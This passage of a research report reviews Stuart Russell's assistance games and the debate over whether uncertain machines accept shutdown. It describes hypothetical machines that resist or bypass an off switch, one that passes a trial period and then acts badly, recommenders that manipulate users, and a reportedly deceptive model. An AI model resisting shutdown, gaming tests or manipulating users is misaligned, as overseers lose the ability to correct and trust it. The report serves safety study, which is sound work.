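| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by driving users to one region of the space of preferences. The content they ended up choosing had no value by their original standards. The penalty prevented most of this. It also worked when the researchers trained the recommender entirely on the neural network's predictions, which matters because a company could not safely experiment on real users with an algorithm it suspected of manipulating them.

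The penalized systems were trained to maximize the sum in the last column, so their high totals there are less impressive than they look. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but for the long-term system it was about 30%, which a company paid by advertisers would notice. They also built an environment in which manipulation is rewarded, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. The study therefore supports Russell's claim about the incentive but not his larger claim about recent politics.

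### Where the work came from

Most of these researchers were at Berkeley or had recently left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell both gave CHAI as their affiliation. Everyone who wrote the recommender study was at Berkeley except Hadfield-Menell, who had moved to MIT. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Fickinger, Critch and three colleagues, all at Berkeley, is about a robot that serves several people at once, each of whom may gain by misleading it about their preferences. The paper gives a way to remove that incentive when people first have to do some of the work themselves.

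The papers got into the main conferences. CHAI (2020) listed seven papers co-authored by its researchers at that year's NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, though not all of them concerned uncertain objectives. Getting other researchers interested was harder. The host of TalkRL told Shah that he had seen one of Shah's posters at a NeurIPS workshop in 2018 and had not understood why the work mattered. Shah said this reaction was reasonably common, and that reinforcement learning researchers could see that the mathematics was good but responded, "okay, but, so what".

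### Lectures and surveys

Russell reached a much larger audience in late 2021, when he gave the Reith Lectures, an annual series on BBC Radio 4. His four lectures covered the prospects for AI, its use in weapons, its effect on jobs, and the problem of control, along with his proposed solution. When Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain two years later, the publisher's description opened by calling him the 2021 Reith lecturer (CHAI, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023*, 2023). In his 2022 essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he called the standard model "a mistake" despite its achievements.

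He and his colleagues also spoke to specialists. The progress report lists keynotes since 2016 at the main general AI conferences, including IJCAI and AAAI (twice), and at conferences on robotics, planning and uncertainty. It does not give the speaker or date of each talk, and it lists no keynotes at NeurIPS or ICML, the leading machine-learning conferences.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers who had published at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the last survey. Each time, the group showed respondents a 2014 statement in which Russell argued that a system optimizing some variables will often set the others to extreme values, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved for their model. As a result, Russell wrote, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The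 group then asked respondents whether this argument points at an important problem.

| Survey | Total respondents | Response rate | "Very important" or "among the most important problems in the field" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 39% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 58% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 54% |

Not every respondent received every question, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, a rise of 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022 is large. It cannot show the book's effect, because the statement is five years older than the book and much else happened in those years, including the arrival of large language models. Respondents could also agree that the problem was important without wanting to work on it, and in 2023 most did not think that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

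### Training on human feedback

While CHAI was developing assistance games, AI companies adopted another way of learning what people want, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a model to human judgements and then train a system to score well on it. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

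OpenAI began by having about 40 contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI fitted a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. The model assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same kind of rule for a noisily rational human at the off switch. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to raise the score of the language model's answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the model that had learned by imitation. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a system that optimizes it too hard finds answers that score well but read badly.

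| | InstructGPT | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Contractors, before release | The person the machine is helping, during the task |
| What the machine learns | One score for each answer | Probabilities for many possible reward functions |
| How it chooses actions | Training favours answers with high scores | It plans its actions and questions together |
| After release | The reward stays fixed until the developer trains again | It goes on learning about the reward |

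The difference matters most when people disagree. Suppose 60% of contractors prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. The reward model would score the short answer about 0.41 higher, and a system that maximized the score would give everyone the short answer. A machine playing an assistance game would treat the split as uncertainty about which answer the current user wanted, and would ask whenever the inconvenience of asking was less than 40% of the value of getting it right.

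Even so, RLHF can produce some of this behaviour. On TalkRL, Shah distinguished how developers train a system from what the system does once trained, and said that training on human feedback could produce a system that acts as though it were in an assistance game. If contractors reward a model for asking a good question when a request is unclear, it may learn to ask. But RLHF does not guarantee that the model asks because it is uncertain about what the user wants, or that it will ask in situations its training did not cover.

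RLHF did not grow out of Russell's proposal. In its best-known early paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. The method built on earlier research into learning from human ratings and comparisons. The paper cited Russell, alongside Nick Bostrom and others, for the worry that a machine's objective may not match human values, and cited his work with Andrew Ng on inverse reinforcement learning as another way to obtain a reward function.

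The two lines of research overlapped. Shah, Russell and others organized a competition called BASALT, in which teams trained Minecraft agents to do tasks such as building a waterfall and taking a picture of it. The tasks were described in words and had no reward function. Teams could use demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or anything else that worked. The winners combined imitation of human players with a good deal of hand-written code.

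## The dispute over deference in 2022 and later tests of it

Russell wanted uncertain machines to ask well-timed questions, and he also expected them to let people switch them off. Critics had been attacking that second claim since before *Human Compatible* came out. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recorded a disagreement among researchers over whether it is desirable or a flaw for a machine to treat a shutdown command as evidence of what people want.

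### A sign error

Ryan Carey, whose work had support from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that it was a bug. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), he asked what happens when programmers make a mistake in the part of the machine that is supposed to learn the reward.

In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action. The risky one is worth 2 if a hidden parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values are equally likely. Only the human knows θ, and the human recommends an action. In 90% of games, the machine has the right formula for the risky action, 2 − 52θ. In the other 10%, it has a plus sign instead of a minus, so it calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ from the human's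 recommendation. As a result, the human gets −50 in 5% of games. Even with the best possible advice, the human's average result is about −1.

Carey then added an off switch that the human can use before the risky action takes effect. The faulty machine ignores it, because stopping is worth 0 and its expected value for continuing is higher. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can recommend the safe action, shut down any machine that does otherwise, and average 0.9. But a faulty machine will bypass the switch if it can. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes a working machine shut down too. The reward could instead equal what the machine would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the machine's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the total.

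The off-switch theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the machine's beliefs about the reward are the right ones given the evidence. Carey objected that people want an off switch for when something else has already gone wrong. He wanted a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work despite large errors elsewhere, and he thought it feasible to describe one within the assistance-game framework.

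Testing would not necessarily catch such errors. Under one proposal, the machine would obey orders during a trial period while checking how well its model predicted them. Carey described a machine that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts its human's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action forever.

### When there is nothing left to learn

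Yudkowsky's objection applies even to a correctly programmed machine. An uncertain machine has a reason to defer as long as people know something about the objective that it does not. But it can get that knowledge by watching them and asking questions. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it maximizes the average of its remaining theories of the objective, as a standard-model machine would. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to avoid being switched off even before reaching it. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference.

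In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explained the problem using the example of a machine that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose, using numbers invented for this report, that making the right thing is worth 100 to people, making the wrong one is worth 0, and people would achieve 60 without the machine. The machine starts making blue paperclips, its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, and the machine rules out blue paperclips.

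Guessing between the other two is now worth 50, and so is making half of each. Accepting shutdown is worth 60, so the machine accepts it, as Russell's argument predicts. Yudkowsky argues that the machine can instead stay on, lose, say, 5 in value finding out which theory is right, and then act on it.

| Machine's choice | Value the machine expects | Value to people who want yellow staples | Value to people who want none of the three |
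|---|---|---|---|
| Guess now | 50 | 0 or 100 | −100 |
| Accept shutdown | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, learn, then act | 95 | 95 | −105 |

The machine's estimates are the same whether or not the truth is among its theories. If people want yellow staples, a machine that refuses to shut down serves them better than they could have served themselves. If they want none of the three, it refuses just as confidently and does them serious harm, shown in the table as a loss of 100 plus 5 for learning.

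More evidence may only make the second machine more confident. Suppose people keep doing something that has a 1% chance if they want red paperclips and a 0.1% chance if they want yellow staples. Both theories make this action unlikely, but Bayes' rule compares only the theories the machine has. The first such action raises the probability of red paperclips from 50% to 91%, and the second raises it to 99%.

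According to Rohin Shah's summary, Russell had replied to this in the book by arguing that a machine should never give any hypothesis zero probability, and that its prior could start with simple hypotheses and expand to more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the data badly. If the machine in the example had given the true theory a probability of 1%, and that theory made the observed action 50% likely, two such actions would leave the machine 98% sure that the theory was true.

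Shah therefore thought both objections were worrying only if nobody could write down even a reasonable prior, which he considered "quite a strong claim". He did see practical difficulties with Russell's answer, because the expanding prior might need too much computation and it was unclear how it would handle changing preferences.

### The exchange of October 2022

Alexander's post also included a short debate between Russell and Yudkowsky. Alexander distinguished a "sovereign" AI, which is so good that nobody would want to stop it, from a "corrigible" one, which people can stop and fix. Yudkowsky argued that a perfect rule for learning human preferences would produce a sovereign, but that an imperfect one would produce a machine that still resisted correction.

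Russell answered that "keep observing" is just another action that the machine can propose. In the off-switch game, the machine lets people veto a proposal unless it is certain what they will decide, in which case it is indifferent to whether they can. A machine that stays on to observe might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so it can rarely be sure that people would approve. In the example above, suppose there is a 10% chance that staying on would leave people with 0. Staying on without permission is then worth 85.5, while asking is worth 91.5, because people would shut the machine down in the bad cases and get 60 instead of 0.

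This is a good answer if the machine takes seriously the possibility that people are right to stop it. The machine with three theories doesn't, because it thinks staying on is better than shutdown under every theory it has. It can only interpret an attempt to switch it off as a mistake, and the off-switch game itself gives it no reason to defer to someone it expects to make mistakes.

Russell thought the example was unfair because it gave zero probability to everything except a universe full of paperclips in one of three colours. He wrote that absolute certainty about something false "should never happen". Yudkowsky replied that the machine does not need to be certain. It stops exploring when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, and by then the average of its theories may still be far from what people want. He expected this of any learning rule that anyone currently knows how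 to state.

They also disagreed about objectives that are almost right. Russell argued that people would probably still do much better than on their own if the machine's final objective gave them at least 99.9% of what the true one would. That is true, but he was measuring the error by its consequences. An objective that looks almost complete can still do great harm, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had shown for objectives that leave something out.

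Alexander declined to judge the debate, but thought it depended on whether the machine could end up with a model of what people want that was wrong and could not be corrected. That seems right. Russell did not produce a prior that would prevent this, and Yudkowsky did not prove that none exists.

### A solution or a restatement?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a broader criticism. He thought a rule for learning the right goal was just another way of specifying the goal, so Russell had only restated the problem. He called the uncertainty a "red herring" and regretted having included assistance games in his curriculum on AI safety. Ngo also said pessimism about Russell's approach was fairly common among alignment researchers, partly because Russell was much more sceptical of deep learning than they were.

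Russell had answered a similar charge from Alexander with an analogy. If someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress, even though it moves the problem up a level. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full list of them. But the analogy makes Russell's position look stronger than it is, because mathematicians can define a correct square root exactly and prove that a method finds it, while nobody has a comparable definition of a correctly inferred preference.

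A defender of Russell's approach argued on a forum for alignment researchers that fully updated deference was a combination of other problems. On this view, if the prior includes the truth and the machine reasons well, its refusal to shut down is good for people. Refusal does harm when the prior is wrong, or when developers choose machines for their ability to act and neglect their ability to form true beliefs. The diagnosis is fair, but it does little to reassure people who wanted an off switch because they expected the prior to be wrong. One researcher who had discussed the matter with Russell understood him to hope that cognitive science could keep up with AI, so that the best available prior would always be good enough.

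### Building one with deep learning

Critics also said that nobody knew how to build such a machine. Alexander wrote that modern AI training has no natural place to insert uncertainty about the objective. Russell replied that this was true only of systems based entirely on deep learning. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, combines a neural network with old-fashioned tree search. Yudkowsky accepted that people could train such systems to pursue precisely defined goals in environments their programmers fully understood, but he did not think anyone could give one a goal about real paperclips in the world rather than the images from its camera.

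In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025), Russell and seven colleagues built an assistant on top of AlphaZero. They used a version of Minecraft in which a person can see the plan of a house but the assistant cannot. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier experiments allowed fewer than 20 possible goals. The reward is 1 for correctly placing or breaking a block and −1 for doing so incorrectly.

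The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from reward. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warned that this could be dangerous because it gives an assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

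AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and a tree search to plan from these predictions. The network has to learn how people behave as well as what they might want, so the researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. They combined imitation of these recordings with planning to create a simulated person for the assistant to practise with.

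They compared the result with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, which is similar to the first stage of RLHF. Both assistants worked with the simulated person on 1,000 houses. Then 16 real people each built a house alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper, and rated the help they received.

| Help | Share of house built by the assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Helpfulness rating by real people (out of 5) |
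|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Imitation-trained assistant | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the others itself.

The network's predictions amount to a probability distribution over possible houses, which answers the complaint that uncertainty doesn't fit into deep learning. Yudkowsky's harder challenge remains unanswered, because a Minecraft grid is the kind of fully understood environment he had already conceded. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the study did not check what happens when the person wants something the assistant's prior excludes. Laidlaw and colleagues did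 not compare their assistant with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this task, and they left language models to future work.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, described REVOIR, a system that uses an existing language model. The model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks a question only when the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

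In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often worked out that it should act first. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked for fewer clarifications when they had more time to think.

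REVOIR's list of interpretations can change with each message, which makes it a rough working version of the expanding prior in Russell's book. Like any prior, it gives no weight to possibilities it leaves out, which here are the interpretations the language model never generates. Language models also simulated the users in the test. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test fairer by giving REVOIR a different internal model of the user from the one that simulated the user, but real people may be ambiguous in ways that neither model predicts.

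### What a machine has to assume about people

Better algorithms would not settle whether the machine has a reason to defer. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an uncertain machine might not defer, either because it does not value learning or because it values learning but is not certain that it will learn people's actual preferences.

The first reason matters because the off-switch result rests on the theorem that free information never lowers expected value. The theorem applies to agents that maximize expected value and expect to update by Bayes' rule, and a machine could follow some other rule. For example, a machine might judge each option by its worst possible outcome. If people never make mistakes, it will still defer, because deferring is at least as good as the alternatives in every case. If people sometimes make mistakes, deferring could let through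 the worst hotel booking, worth −40, so it would switch itself off instead, which is harmless but would make the machine unsellable.

Neth's second reason applies to machines that do maximize expected value. A person's decision at the switch is evidence of what the person chose, and the machine needs further assumptions to infer what the person wants. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. The condition about the agent's knowledge is demanding, since people may most need an off switch when they have noticed something the machine has missed. The conditions are sufficient together, but weaker ones might also be sufficient.

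Including the person's true goal in the robot's prior is not always enough either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot helping someone build one of two shapes out of blocks. For the first shape, the person's only good move is to put the next block at the side. For the second, the side and the top are equally good. The person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of 20% and assumes that people act as though they were working alone. A block at the side raises that probability only to one third, and a block on top rules the shape out, so the robot's next block completes the wrong shape either way.

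The robot does better if it assumes that people choose their moves to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could show this by placing a block at the top, so a block placed at the side suggests that they want the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that such reasoning identifies the person's goal in a single step, but only for a restricted class of games.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports the critics on a more general question. It proves that no agent maximizing a single reward function can meet all five of MIRI's 2015 criteria for corrigibility in every problem of a certain class. These problems include an off switch and an action that lets the agent replace its future rewards with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward. The original off-switch game has no such action, so its theorem still stands. The paper proposes giving the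 agent separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that it considers its task only after satisfying the safety requirements. This is closer to Carey's separate shutdown module than to Russell's hope that deference would follow from uncertainty.

### Russell's regret about "alignment"

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026). According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regretted it, because it had led people to think that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly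 what they want, which he considered unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run.

He still used the term "standard model" and made much the same case against it as in 2019.

Russell and his critics Carey and Yudkowsky all assumed that nobody would get the objective exactly right. They disagree about whether a machine's uncertainty will make it accept correction. According to InternetUA, Russell proposed to rely on regulation as well as the design of the machines. He criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow down AI development, and called instead for governments to require certification before a model's release, as they do for passenger aircraft.
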